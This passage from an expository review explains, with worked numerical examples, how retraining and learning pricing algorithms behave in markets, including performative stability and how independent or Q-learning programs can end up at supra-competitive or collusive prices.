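They do prove a negative result for one family of systems constructed for the purpose. In this family the radius is 1 + ε, where ε is now a small excess rather than the sensitivity, and a hidden quantity shifts the data by Δ in one of two directions. The two directions lead to equilibria that are far apart, each Δ/ε from zero. The data are so noisy that for a long time nobody can reliably tell the true direction. With a radius of 1.01, the standard deviation of the noise is about 28 times Δ. In every round that a learner is on the wrong side, the agents' combined loss is at least Δ²/2 higher than at equilibrium.

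The expected total loss of every local learner therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A local learner is any method in which each agent uses only its own past actions and observations. Sharing information would not help, because the proof also covers a central learner that sees everything. But the result holds only for a limited time, which is 1/(2ε) rounds in the proof, or 50 rounds at a radius of 1.01 and one round at 1.5. It therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every system with a radius above 1, at least for noisy data over this period, but does not show which of those systems agents can learn.

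Another problem with treating a radius of 1 as a sharp boundary between learnable and unlearnable systems is that the convergence theorem assumes agents compute their best responses exactly, while the negative result assumes heavy noise. At a radius of 0.99 with the same noise, the two possible equilibria are just as far apart and the data are just as uninformative, so the proof still works. The negative result therefore seems to come from noise close to the threshold, on either side of it. The convergence theorem is more useful for this subject because it shows that, below 1, the outcome of exact retraining eventually stops depending on its starting point.

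### How large a step the learners take

Full retraining moves a model directly to its best response. Many learning programs instead take a small step towards it, and the step size can determine whether they converge. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study forecasters who all predict the same outcome. Each forecaster's model pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, with a strength that Piliouras and Yu compare to a hedge fund's capital. The forecasters divide a fixed total weight among several inputs. In every round, they shift some of it towards the inputs that would have reduced their error, by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

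Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, sufficiently small learning rates lead to the stable point for a given amount of influence. They also prove that, with two inputs and any fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic once the forecasters' combined influence is large enough. Chaotic, as Li and Yorke define it, means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that any two of them lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again. Adding forecasters raises the combined influence, so a learning rate that works for a few of them may fail for many.

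One of their simulations has a combined influence of 14 and a stable weight of 0.7 on the first input. With a learning rate of 0.05, their formula moves the weight from 0.2 to 0.998, then 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, with no sign of settling. Halving the learning rate gives 0.91, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69, approaching 0.7. Full retraining would do worse, because it would multiply any deviation from 0.7 by 14, and the weight would soon bounce between 0 and 1. The weight can therefore settle even when the combined influence is far too strong for full retraining, provided the learning rate is low enough.

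The forecasters in the chaos proof all start with the same model and use the same learning rate, so they stay identical in every round, even as the model they share becomes unpredictable. The result is a warning about stability and gives no reason to expect agents to become different from one another. It also depends on forecasts that push outcomes away from the predicted values, and Piliouras and Yu test it on simulated data, not on real funds.

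### Stability over a whole history

Some systems have no stable model. For example, suppose a school gives extra help to students whose forecast chance of graduating is a half or less, and that the help always works and students without it always drop out. If the school forecasts 0, everyone gets help and graduates, so it retrains and forecasts 1. Then nobody gets help and everyone drops out, so it goes back to forecasting 0. Perdomo and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show why they need to limit sensitivity. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite research on Wisconsin public schools in which students' likelihood of graduating does jump at such a cutoff.

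The school does better if it retrains on all its past data instead of just the latest year. Its forecasts are then 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, getting closer to 1/2. No single forecast is stable, since at 1/2 everyone graduates and above it nobody does. But over the whole history about half the students graduate, and no fixed forecast would have done much better on the same records.

Farina and Perdomo turn this into a general theorem about regret, which is a learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round goes to zero, whatever data it receives. If a learner uses such an algorithm, the mixture that picks each of its past models with equal probability becomes performatively stable. The theorem requires a bounded loss but assumes nothing about how people respond to the model, so it covers sudden jumps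 and very strong influence. For losses with enough curvature, retraining on the full history is a no-regret algorithm.

The theorem extends to any number of learners, as long as each uses a no-regret algorithm on its own data. There is no threshold to stay below. If each of the four producers responds to its rivals' average output over all past weeks, an initial output of 21 is followed by 18.5, 20.4 and 20.06. If each responded only to the latest week, their outputs would swing ever more widely.

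This more general result guarantees a weaker kind of stability. For several learners, the mixture consists of whole past weeks, which keeps together the models that all the firms used in the same week. If each firm picked a past week independently, it could face combinations of models that never occurred, and the guarantee would no longer apply. We therefore learn more from the theorem about the firms' combined history than about what any of them should deploy next. Their models may keep changing and stay different from one another.

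Regret is also calculated with the recorded data held fixed, so a firm with no regret might still have earned more from a model that would have produced different data. Farina and Perdomo cite constructed cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss.

Even so, there is a good reason to accept a mixture. Anagnostides and colleagues showed earlier in 2026 that when sensitivity is too high to meet Perdomo and colleagues' condition, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable even if one exists.

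### Which assumptions real markets meet

The basic theory assumes a fixed distribution map. Perdomo and colleagues write that deploying the same model at two different times "must induce the same distribution". But real demand changes with the weather, the season and the arrival of new competitors, which Fybish and Susnjak would call exogenous shifts. These may be a mild problem if they are rare compared with retraining. When B's constant jumps from 12 to 16 while both firms are charging 4, their prices come within 0.07 of the new equilibrium in two weeks. If demand changes substantially every week, the equilibrium keeps moving and the firms never reach it, and shocks that hit both firms may make their prices move together for reasons unrelated to learning.

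Under this map, the environment also responds to each model as if it were the first, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains. Shoppers who have learned to wait for a sale are responding to earlier prices too. Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend on the full history of models, but they then guarantee only that no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data that actually occurred.

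Smooth responses are plausible when products differ and customers switch gradually. They are less plausible on a comparison site that lists the cheapest offer first, where a one-cent price cut can make sales jump. The curvature condition is also doubtful for large neural networks. The two-firm profit has a single peak in price, but a large network's loss generally does not have a single valley in the network's settings, and the convergence theorems of Perdomo, Narang, Mahrous and their co-authors do not directly cover it.

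Each firm also has a limited number of sales to learn from, so it cannot compute its best response exactly. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) analyses this problem with the example of competing banks. When one bank tightens its lending rules, rejected applicants go to the others, which changes those banks' data. The paper shows that the uncertainty in each round's models includes error carried over from all earlier rounds.

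Below the threshold, the accumulated error stays limited. If each of our two firms misses its best reply by at most 0.1 every week, a bound from Mahrous and Di Pietro implies that their prices end up within about 0.13 of 4. In an otherwise similar market with a radius of 0.95, the same weekly errors could leave prices as much as 2 away from equilibrium. Noise alone could then make two firms look persistently different or persistently overpriced.

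The spectral radius of an actual market would be useful to know but is hard to measure. Each entry in the matrix describes how one firm would respond if another changed its model and everything else stayed the same. Ordinary sales records rarely show this, because a rise in demand can lead both firms to change their prices in the same week. Mahrous and Di Pietro leave the measurement to future work and support their theory with simulations. Randomly changing one firm's prices would separate its influence from shared shocks, though the experiment would have to run long enough for the other firm to retrain.

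## How correlated prices mislead independent learners

With equal demand, the two firms settled at the competitive price of 4 because both programs started with the information that raising their own price by 1 loses two customers. Most sellers also have to estimate how many customers a price increase loses. If the rival's price tends to rise and fall with a firm's own, the firm will underestimate this loss, and both firms can end up charging high prices even though neither ever sees the other's price.

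### A demand line that is too flat

Suppose A and B have three weeks of records produced by the usual formula, sales = 12 − 2 × own price + rival's price.

| Week | A's price | B's price | A's sales | B's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 |

A's program uses only A's prices and sales. The straight line that fits them best is

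sales = 14.4 − 1.5 × own price

The true slope is −2. The estimate is too flat because B tended to charge more in the weeks when A did, which kept some of A's customers from leaving. This is omitted-variable bias. The regression leaves out B's price, so its estimate of the effect of A's price includes part of the effect of B's.

Profit on the fitted line is highest at a price of 4.8. B's records give the same line, so both firms charge 4.8 in week 4. Each sells exactly the 7.2 units predicted, so refitting doesn't change the line, and both firms stay at 4.8.

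A's best reply to a price of 4.8 is 4.2, which would earn a profit of 35.28 instead of 34.56. But the fitted line predicts a profit of only 34.02 at 4.2, so the program never tries it.

For the general case, let k be the slope from regressing the rival's price on one's own. It tells us how much higher the rival's price is, on average, when one's own price is higher by 1. In the table, k is 0.5 for both firms. If A's past prices average m and B's average n, then in weeks when A charges p, B charges n + k(p − m) on average. Putting this into the demand formula gives A's fitted line:

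sales = (12 + n − km) − (2 − k) × p

The fitted slope is −2 + k, and the price that looks best is

p = (12 + n − km) / (2(2 − k))

A price confirms itself if both firms charge it and it equals both past averages. Setting p = m = n gives 2(2 − k)p = 12 + (1 − k)p, and so

p = 12 / (3 − k)

This is 4 when k is 0, 4.8 when k is 0.5, and 6, the monopoly price, when k is 1. When k is 1, the two prices always move together, so each firm records how customers respond when both prices rise, which is what a monopolist selling both products would want to know. A negative k brings the price below 4. For example, if A charges 2 and then 4 while B charges 4 and then 2, k is −1 and both firms settle at 3.

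Baek and colleagues show that, when the firms' past prices vary equally, the self-confirming price is the one they would choose if each counted a fraction k of its rival's profit as its own. Neither firm does this, and nothing in the programs rewards a high price or punishes undercutting, so a price of 4.8 is above the competitive level but not collusive.

In *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) examined the conjecture that demand models which leave out competitors might still capture the effects of competition. They found that prices could end up below, at or above the competitive level, depending on the starting conditions. For each price, they constructed a three-period history without noise after which prices stay there, much as in the table. This shows which prices can last, without showing which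 ones firms are likely to reach. We chose the correlation in the table by hand, and real firms would need some reason to have it.

### How independent experiments become correlated

Baek and colleagues show that the programs can create the correlation themselves. In their model, each firm first sets random prices around its own average, independently of its rivals' prices, so k starts near zero. It then stops experimenting and refits its demand line to its whole history every week.

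Suppose that A and B both try prices around 3 for ten weeks, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that k happens to be exactly zero. Both programs estimate the slope correctly and raise their price to 3.75, the best reply to an average rival price of 3. A's program predicts sales of 7.5 units. But B has moved to 3.75 as well, so A sells 8.25. Refitting attributes the extra sales to customers who hardly mind a higher price, and both firms raise their prices again. If sales contain no random noise, the next weeks go like this:

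| Week | k in the records so far | Price both firms charge |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 4.64 |
| 13 | 0.87 | 5.51 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 5.80 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 5.88 |

If the firms explore around 5 instead, both first cut their price to 4.25. Each program predicts 8.5 sales, but its firm makes only 7.75 because the other firm has cut its price too. This first cut moves both firms towards the competitive price, but the resulting data make price cuts look less worthwhile than they are, so in week 12 both firms go back up to 4.92.

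The final prices therefore depend on the starting prices. When the effect of each program's own price was known, retraining made the starting prices irrelevant. Here, firms that explored around 3 end near 6, and those that explored around 5 stay near 5. Baek and colleagues prove a general version for firms that all explore around the same average price, in the limit of very little exploratory variation and a very long pricing phase. If that average is between the competitive and monopoly prices, it becomes the final price. Otherwise, the firms end at the monopoly price, or at the highest price allowed if that is lower.

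### Why the correlation lasts

To analyze long histories, the proof uses what Baek and colleagues call the price-moments equation. The equation tracks each firm's average price so far, U, and the accumulated variances and covariances of the firms' prices, V. Time τ is the total number of weeks so far divided by the number of exploratory weeks, and P is the vector of current prices.

dU/dτ = (P − U) / τ

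dV/dτ = (P − U)(P − U)ᵀ

The first line moves each average towards the current price, more slowly as the history gets longer. The second multiplies the gap between A's price and A's average by the gap between B's price and B's average, then adds the product to the covariance between A and B. The product is positive whenever both prices are above their averages or both are below. A's k is the covariance divided by the variance of A's prices, and the pricing formula above then gives A's next price. As both phases grow longer, the prices of the real, noisy process approach this smooth path.

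The correlation does not fade as the firms collect more data. Suppose both firms are pricing below their averages. The product of the gaps can turn negative only if one firm, say A, first crosses back above its average. When A's price equals its average, a new week of data does not change A's estimate of the slope. It changes only the intercept, which is falling because B is still bringing down its own average price. A's price therefore cannot rise past its average. The same argument applies in reverse when both firms are above their averages.

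Once the firms start moving their prices in the same direction relative to their averages, they continue to do so, and the covariance keeps accumulating. Each firm then charges more than its best reply to its rival's average past price, which prevents prices from settling at or below the competitive level.

### Which starting prices lead to high prices

The outcome depends on whether the firms' first price adjustments go in the same direction. Baek and colleagues use the term "best-response cones" for the two sets of starting averages from which they do. In the upper cone, every firm's average exploration price is above its best reply to its rivals' average, and in the lower cone every firm's is below it. In our market, averages of 5 for A and 4.5 for B are in the upper cone, because the best replies are 4.125 and 4.25, so both firms cut their prices. Averages of 5 for A and 3.5 for B are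 in neither cone, because A cuts its price to 3.875 while B raises its price to 4.25.

From the upper cone, all prices stay above the competitive level throughout the pricing phase, while from the lower cone they rise above it after a while. The theorem does not show that the firms end up charging the same price. Firms that explore around the same average are alike from the start, and the loop adds a shared error about their customers.

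With two firms, the cones cover at least a quarter of all possible pairs of averages. If firms choose their averages independently across the whole range, this share shrinks exponentially as the number of firms grows. But Baek and colleagues argue that firms are more likely to experiment near recent market prices. If two firms set the ends of a price band at random and the others explore within it, the chance of landing in a cone is at least a quarter and rises with the number of firms. They also prove that two firms always end up in a cone or on its edge, wherever they start. A new round of independent exploration from inside a cone would lead to supra-competitive prices.

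Simulations suggest the cones understate the problem. When ten firms explored within a common band, their average final price was above the competitive level in 79 per cent of the bands tested. These averages ranged from about 2 per cent below the competitive level to the monopoly price.

When firms explore near the competitive price, where prices end up depends on chance. The simulated duopoly of Baek and colleagues is the same as our market except for its units. In one test, both firms explored prices around 3.96 in our units. Prices stayed near 4 in about a quarter of the runs and moved close to 6 in the rest. More variation during exploration brought prices closer to 4, because it gave each firm more price changes that were unrelated to its rival's.

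### Simulated rents in Boston

Baek and colleagues also tested the mechanism in a model of the Boston rental market with 801 representative rentals, each treated as a separate firm, and 920 representative households. The model draws on demand estimates by Calder-Wang and Kim. It sets costs so that the observed rents are the competitive rents, which makes monopoly rents typically about 25 per cent higher. Each rental's program fits a simple demand curve to its own history and ignores the other rentals.

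After 50 exploratory periods and 450 pricing periods, the median rent was above the competitive level for most of the starting levels tested. The tenth percentile was also above it, except when exploration centred close to competitive rents. In all four settings used to test speed, rents exceeded the competitive level within five pricing periods, and most of the increase came within the first 50.

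These simulations show that the bias does not require linear demand or identical firms. They are not evidence that Boston rents are too high, since the model assumes that observed rents are competitive. The design also makes a shared direction likely, because it moves every property's average exploratory rent up or down by a common percentage before adding individual variation. Every program also starts at the same time, keeps all its old data and never experiments again. Baek and colleagues treat the common start as a simplification and leave continued experiments to future work, but other researchers have studied continued experiments and found quite different results.

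### Experiments that continue

In *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026), sellers keep experimenting with their prices. Each seller holds a central price for a batch of periods and makes small random changes around it. It then fits a demand line to that batch alone and moves some or all of the way to the price that looks best. Later batches are longer and use smaller price changes. Prices converge to the competitive level if the sellers' random changes are independent of each other and customers respond strongly enough to a seller's own price compared with its rivals' prices.

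The two results are compatible because the programs learn from different data. In Baek and colleagues' model, the firms' joint price adjustments become the main source of variation in the records. In Light and Wang's model, the central prices may also drift together between batches, but they stay fixed within each batch, so the drift never enters the regression.

The bias returns if the experiments are correlated. Suppose both firms switch between a low and a high price, the gap between the two prices is the same for both firms, and neither firm records the other's price. Light and Wang show that k is then the probability that B charges its high price when A does, minus the probability that B charges its high price when A charges its low one. If these probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent, k is 0.5 and both firms in our market end up at 4.8. If the firms always switch together, k is 1 and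 they end up at 6.

Firms could change prices on the same schedule without planning to. Repricing companies may update many clients' prices in one batch, and platforms limit how often software can submit changes, which leads sellers to update in the same time windows. Light and Wang cite Musolff's finding that repricing tools on Amazon often reset prices at night.

A seller can remove the bias from a particular rival by recording that rival's price and including it in the regression, even if their experiments are correlated. If every seller observes every price, the market reaches the competitive price. But observing only some rivals can push prices below that level. Suppose two small sellers both watch a large one but not each other. Their experiments have a correlation of 0.7 with the large seller's and 0.3 with each other's, and all three have the same variance. Once the regression holds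 the large seller's price constant, the small sellers' prices tend to move in opposite directions, with a slope of about −0.37, which makes customers look more price-sensitive than they are.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies a case between these models. Its programs refit to the whole history, as in the model of Baek and colleagues, but add an independent random change to every price. If these changes never get smaller, prices converge to the competitive level. The proof requires a lot of exploration relative to the rivals' influence on sales, but that condition seems stricter than necessary. In 18 simulated settings that fell short of it by a factor of 10 to 100, the error in prices still shrank at the predicted rate.

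If the changes shrink over time, average prices can still settle, but at levels that differ from run to run. Wu and Zeevi trace these levels to the same equations that Cooper and colleagues had found without noise or exploration. When two simulated firms reduced their exploration at the same rate, most runs ended above the competitive price. When one firm explored much more than the other, the results clustered around the competitive price and the near-monopoly outcomes disappeared. This fits the definition of k as covariance divided by the variance of a firm's own price, since a firm that varies its price far more than its rival has a k close to zero and learns nearly the right slope.

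In our market, a firm that never stops varying its price at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3, loses about 0.18 a week out of a profit of 32. Wu and Zeevi argue that firms would accept this loss to avoid being the one that explores less and learns the wrong slope. A firm can do better still by recording its rivals' prices, learning the true demand formula and letting its exploration fade. Wu and Zeevi conclude that this is the best strategy whatever the rivals do, and that high prices among sellers who ignore each other are failures to learn.

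That conclusion depends on sellers continuing to explore while ignoring their rivals' prices. Two firms that have stopped exploring and are stuck at a price of 4.8 earn 34.56 each, more than the 32 each would earn if both learned the true demand. Either firm could still gain for a while if it alone learned the true demand, but it can't tell from its records that anything is wrong.

### Programs that fit no demand curve

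Many learning programs never estimate demand. A bandit algorithm, for example, records the average profit at each price on a list and increasingly charges the price that has done best. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) let two sellers run such algorithms, neither of which took account of the other seller's prices. Long-run prices were competitive when random noise in sales was large compared with the effect of a price change. When the noise was small, prices were above the competitive level and could reach the monopoly price, because the two programs' price experiments became correlated.

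Baek and colleagues describe the extreme case without noise. Both firms use the same deterministic rule, and their internal records coincide after two rounds. From the third round on, their policies are also identical and they always charge the same price, which is convergence in the fullest sense. If the available prices are 4, 5 and 6, each program then records profits of 32, 35 and 36, all from rounds in which both firms charged the same price, and chooses 6. It never records the profit of 40 that it would earn by charging 5 against a rival at 6.

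Noise can disrupt this, since A and B may not have lucky weeks at the same time. Later work by Douglas and colleagues extended the noiseless result to every deterministic bandit algorithm, provided both firms use the same one. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) reports that they also showed that lasting random exploration prevents this outcome.

Two programs can become linked even if they explore at random. Banchio and Mantegazza called this spontaneous coupling in a 2022 study of reinforcement learners that choose between two actions. Suppose the choice is between prices of 4.5 and 6, and each program updates its profit estimate only for the price it has just charged. While both firms charge 4.5, both estimates for 4.5 sink towards 33.75, and the estimates for 6 stay the same. If the estimates for 6 are higher, both programs may return to 6 at about the same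 time. Each then records a profit of 36 for that price, although it would have earned only 27 if it had moved alone. In Rawat's summary of the finding, rare exploration lets these correlated errors synchronise the programs, and prices go through repeated high phases without any punishment. But the effect depends on slow learning, and Baek and colleagues note that it can disappear with other learning rates.

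Bichler and colleagues proved that a class of mean-based algorithms avoids this problem and reaches the competitive equilibrium in repeated price competition. These algorithms rarely charge a price that would have earned clearly less than another against the prices the rival actually charged. Against a rival at 6, a price of 4 or 5 earns 40 and a price of 6 earns only 36, so two such algorithms would not stay at 6. The class includes well-known methods such as Exp3 and multiplicative weights, so ignoring rivals does not by itself produce high prices.

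Learning settings may also matter less than the market. Rawat varied many factors at once in simulated auctions. When bidders had no budget limits, the number of bidders affected revenue more than any learning parameter. Auctions differ from shops that post prices, but the result is a reason to be cautious about simulations with only two sellers.

### Errors that are correlated before anyone sells

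In all these models, the shared error comes from the market's own records. Firms can also start with correlated errors from similar training data, common benchmarks or shared pre-trained models. Such errors hurt consumers in the discount model of Jo and colleagues.

The firms gain from this correlation only if customers are price-sensitive enough, and the threshold depends on the size of the discount and the mix of customers. Suppose the full price yields twice the profit of the discounted price, and three quarters of customers are willing to pay the full price. As long as both firms find it worthwhile to follow their algorithms, they earn more from correlated errors than from independent ones if fewer than a third of those customers would still pay the full price when the other firm offers a discount. If more would, independent errors are at least as profitable.

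In a simplified empirical study, Jo and colleagues found that two firms choosing their type of model, or deciding whether to share training data, could end up with correlated models in equilibrium. They suggest that courts might treat a firm's choice of a less accurate model to match a competitor as evidence of an agreement, because without one, the choice would go against the firm's interest. That test would miss the firms at 4.8, because each firm's program chooses the price that looks most profitable in its own records.

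## What agents learn from rivals' prices and profits

The two firms stuck at 4.8 could not see each other's prices, but many real sellers can. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon's data service lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product. Recording the rival's price would have corrected both firms' estimates of demand and brought their prices back down to 4. But a program that records its rival's prices may also learn to answer a price cut with one of its own, which can hold prices up.

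### Q-learning step by step

Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, is a kind of reinforcement learning that needs no demand formula. The program keeps a table instead. In the version that matters here, each row stands for a pair of prices that the two firms might have charged last week, and each column for a price that the program could charge now. Each entry estimates the resulting profit, counting this week and all later weeks. If the only possible prices in our market are 4, 5 and 6, the table has nine rows and three columns. Every week, A's program does the following:

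1. It finds the row for last week's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row, but sometimes explores by picking a price at random.
3. It records its profit and B's price.
4. It updates the one entry it has just used, and no others:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × highest entry in the next row)

The next row is the one for the prices both firms just charged. The learning rate, α, sets how much weight a new result gets. The discount factor, δ, sets how much next week's profit counts compared with this week's.

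Suppose both firms charged 6 last week, α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, and A's entry for charging 5 in this row is 700. A charges 5, B stays at 6, and A earns 40 instead of the 36 it would have earned at 6. If B has often cut its price after weeks like this one, the highest entry in the next row might be only 660. The new result is then worth 40 + 0.95 × 660 = 667, and the entry for charging 5 falls from 700 to 696.7. A now rates undercutting slightly lower, despite the higher profit this week, because in its table undercutting leads to lower profits later.

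### Programs that learned to punish

A single Q-learner is guaranteed to find the best policy in an unchanging environment if it explores enough, but this guarantee doesn't hold when two Q-learners face each other, so Calvano and colleagues studied that case by simulation. Each of two firms chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and remembered both prices from the previous period, which required a table of 3,375 entries. The programs began by choosing at random and explored less over time. A run ended when neither program's preferred response to any pair of previous prices had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 periods on average.

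Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a profit gain, which is 0 per cent at the competitive profit and 100 per cent at the monopoly profit. In our market these profits are 32 and 36, so two firms that both charge 5 and earn 35 have a profit gain of 75 per cent. The programs' gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and 85 per cent for the combination the researchers examined most closely. In our market, 85 per cent would mean both firms charge about 5.2. The programs' gain fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

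High profits alone don't show collusion, so the researchers also tested what held the prices up. Once a pair of programs had settled, they forced one to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their learned policies again. The other program cut its price in the next period. Both prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the price war made the original cut unprofitable.

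A short price war would be enough in our market too. Here both firms start at 6 and A undercuts once:

| Week | A's price | B's price | A's profit | A's profit if it had stayed at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 40 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 36 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

A gains 4 from the price cut in week 1, then loses 4 in week 2 and 1 in week 3. At a discount factor of 0.95, those losses are worth 4.7 in week 1, so the cut is unprofitable, but at 0.35 they are worth only 1.5, so it is profitable. In the simulations, the profit gain at a discount factor of 0.35 was only 16 per cent, and most of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore cannot punish a rival's price cut, also charged close to the competitive price.

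The price war is probably a punishment for cutting prices, rather than prices simply drifting back to their resting point after a disturbance. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which a simple drift back would not explain. The programs were also close to making the best reply to each other, with an average profit about 0.2 per cent below what the best reply would have earned. So the Q-learners' high prices count as collusion, unlike those of the two firms stuck at 4.8.

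The two programs in each pair had identical settings, costs and demand, but they did not always become alike. They settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of runs and on two different prices in 37 per cent. In the rest, their prices cycled. Each program's learning was also specific to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with one from another run and turned off exploration, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

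### Results of prices not charged

A Q-learner uses its rival's price only to choose a row in its Q-table. It could also use that price to work out what it would have earned at a different price of its own. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares programs that do this with programs that do not.

In the basic market, two firms sell the same product, which costs 2 to make. Customers buy from the cheaper firm and pay at most 10. The pricing programs ignore future profits and have no memory of past prices, so neither has any reason to punish the other for undercutting it. When the programs updated their profit estimate only for the price they had just charged, the median final price over 100 runs was 8.34. When they updated their estimates for every price, all 100 runs ended after about 105 periods at 2.13, a competitive price in this market.

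Our market shows the reason. Suppose that both firms charge 6 and that each program's table, which now covers only this week's profit, has 36 for a price of 6 and 34 for a price of 5. A program that updates only the price it charges keeps earning 36 and never corrects the 34. A program that updates every price uses B's price and the demand formula to calculate that 5 would have earned 40. With a learning rate of 0.1, its entry for 5 overtakes its entry for 6 after four weeks. Once both firms charge 5, the same calculation gives a higher profit for 4, which would earn 36 instead of 35.

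This requires a lot of information, since the program has to see the rival's price and know how customers respond. But Asker and colleagues found that much less information was enough. A firm that sells 8 units at a price of 5 can't expect to sell more than 8 at a price of 6, so any entry in its table that implies more is too high. Programs that knew only that demand does not rise with price, and corrected their tables accordingly, ended between 2.03 and 3.84. Random exploration was less effective. Even when the programs explored enough to try every price at least 48 times, the median was 4.15.

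Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found a similar result in a larger comparison of seven standard learning algorithms. Pairs of algorithms that used the rival's price to evaluate every option reached competitive prices within the first 10,000 periods. Pairs that learned only from their own results took a median of 600,000 periods, though prices stayed near the maximum when two copies of an algorithm called UCB learned this way.

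The results of Asker and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Calvano and colleagues, who found near-competitive prices for programs without memory. Those programs also updated only their estimate for the price they had charged. But the two studies used different kinds of demand and different amounts of exploration, and either could explain the difference in prices.

Updating every price also does not fully prevent high prices. When Asker and colleagues gave the programs a memory of last period's prices and a discount factor of 0.95, the median price was 6.25 even with full updating. The program could calculate what an undercut would have earned that period, but not how the rival would have responded afterwards. Its estimate of that response came from its starting table or from old experiments and could stay wrong forever, so a program may decide against undercutting to avoid a price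 war that would not have happened.

With the same memory and discount factor, programs that updated only the price they charged reached a median price of 10, the monopoly price. The median was 8.75 when they had the same memory but gave no weight to the future. Most of the increase above the competitive level therefore did not depend on the threat of punishment.

### How a high price gets locked in

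*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) analyses mathematically how Q-learners can get stuck. Suppose that every entry starts at zero and that both programs happen to charge 6 every week while they are still exploring. In the row for two prices of 6, the entry for charging 6 again rises above zero, and the entries for 4 and 5 stay at zero because neither program has tried them. When exploration ends, both programs keep charging 6, without ever having learned that undercutting is profitable.

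Chica and colleagues prove that the probability of this is above zero and calculate a minimum for it. They derive the minimum from this one lucky sequence of choices, so it shows that lock-in is possible but gives little indication of how common it is. By the same argument, two programs that happened to charge 4 throughout would lock in the competitive price. The random choices made during exploration determine the outcome, so two markets with identical programs can end up at different prices.

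Chica and colleagues distinguish "genuine" from "spurious" collusion, terms they take from later work by Calvano and co-authors. Collusion is genuine if punishment sustains the high price, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. The lock-in described above is spurious. Q-learning can also produce genuine collusion, and Chica and colleagues give conditions on the table under which the learned policy punishes undercutting. Repeating the forced price cut can show which kind a market has. If the rival does not respond and the cut is profitable, the collusion is spurious.

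### Copying the most profitable rival

Firms that can see each other's prices and profits can follow a simple rule, which is to copy whatever the most successful firm did last time. *Evolving Rules* (2025) defines this rule for firms that choose how much to produce. Each firm picks the quantity that earned any firm in the industry the highest profit in the previous period. In 1997 the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that if firms follow this rule and occasionally experiment, they eventually produce so much that the price falls to cost.

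The four producers from earlier have no costs and face a market price of 100 minus their total output. In equilibrium each makes 20 units and earns 400. If one producer tries 22, the price falls to 18, so that producer earns 396 and the others earn 360. Expanding lowered its profit by 4 but lowered each rival's by 40, which makes it the most profitable firm in the market. The others copy it, the price drops to 12, and everyone earns 264. The next producer to expand will again do better than its rivals. This continues until each makes 25 units and the price is zero. A producer that then cut back to 24 would raise the price to 1 and earn 24, but its rivals would earn 25 each, so nobody would copy it.

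Copying also lowers prices in our two-firm market. From the demand formula,

A's profit − B's profit = (A's price − B's price) × (12 − 2 × (A's price + B's price))

The cheaper firm earns more whenever the two prices add up to more than 6. If both firms charge 4 and A tries 3, A's profit falls from 32 to 30, but B's falls to 28, so B copies A. The process stops when both charge 3, which is below the competitive price, and each firm earns 27 instead of 32. The earlier formula gives the same price for k = −1, where each firm acts as if its rival's profit were its own loss.

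When firms copy the most profitable firm, their actions become identical almost immediately and prices end up low. Convergence therefore does not necessarily raise prices.

People in laboratory markets sometimes copy their rivals. In 1999 Huck, Normann and Oechssler had volunteers act as producers and varied what they could see. Markets became more competitive when players saw their rivals' quantities and profits, and less competitive when they learned more about demand and costs. But the effect may not last. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2015), Friedman, Huck and colleagues showed players only everyone's quantities and profits, and prices approached cost within 50 periods. As the experiment continued to 1,200 periods, pairs of players cut production almost to the monopoly level. The early result supports Vega-Redondo's argument, but the later one suggests that people stop copying once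 they see that it lowers their profits.

Copying a rival's price without regard to profit can instead lead to prices above the competitive level. Baek and colleagues report a 2026 result by Yang and co-authors on sellers that estimate demand without accounting for competitors. These sellers reach the competitive price if they only vary their prices independently, but can settle above it if they also imitate each other's prices. This fits the earlier account of misjudged demand, since imitation makes the two prices rise and fall together.

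### Language models that set prices

A Q-learner starts with no knowledge of markets, but a language model has already been trained on a huge amount of text, much of it about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, first appeared in 2024) tested how such models behave as sellers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the latest version of that paper and repeats its main experiment with a different model.

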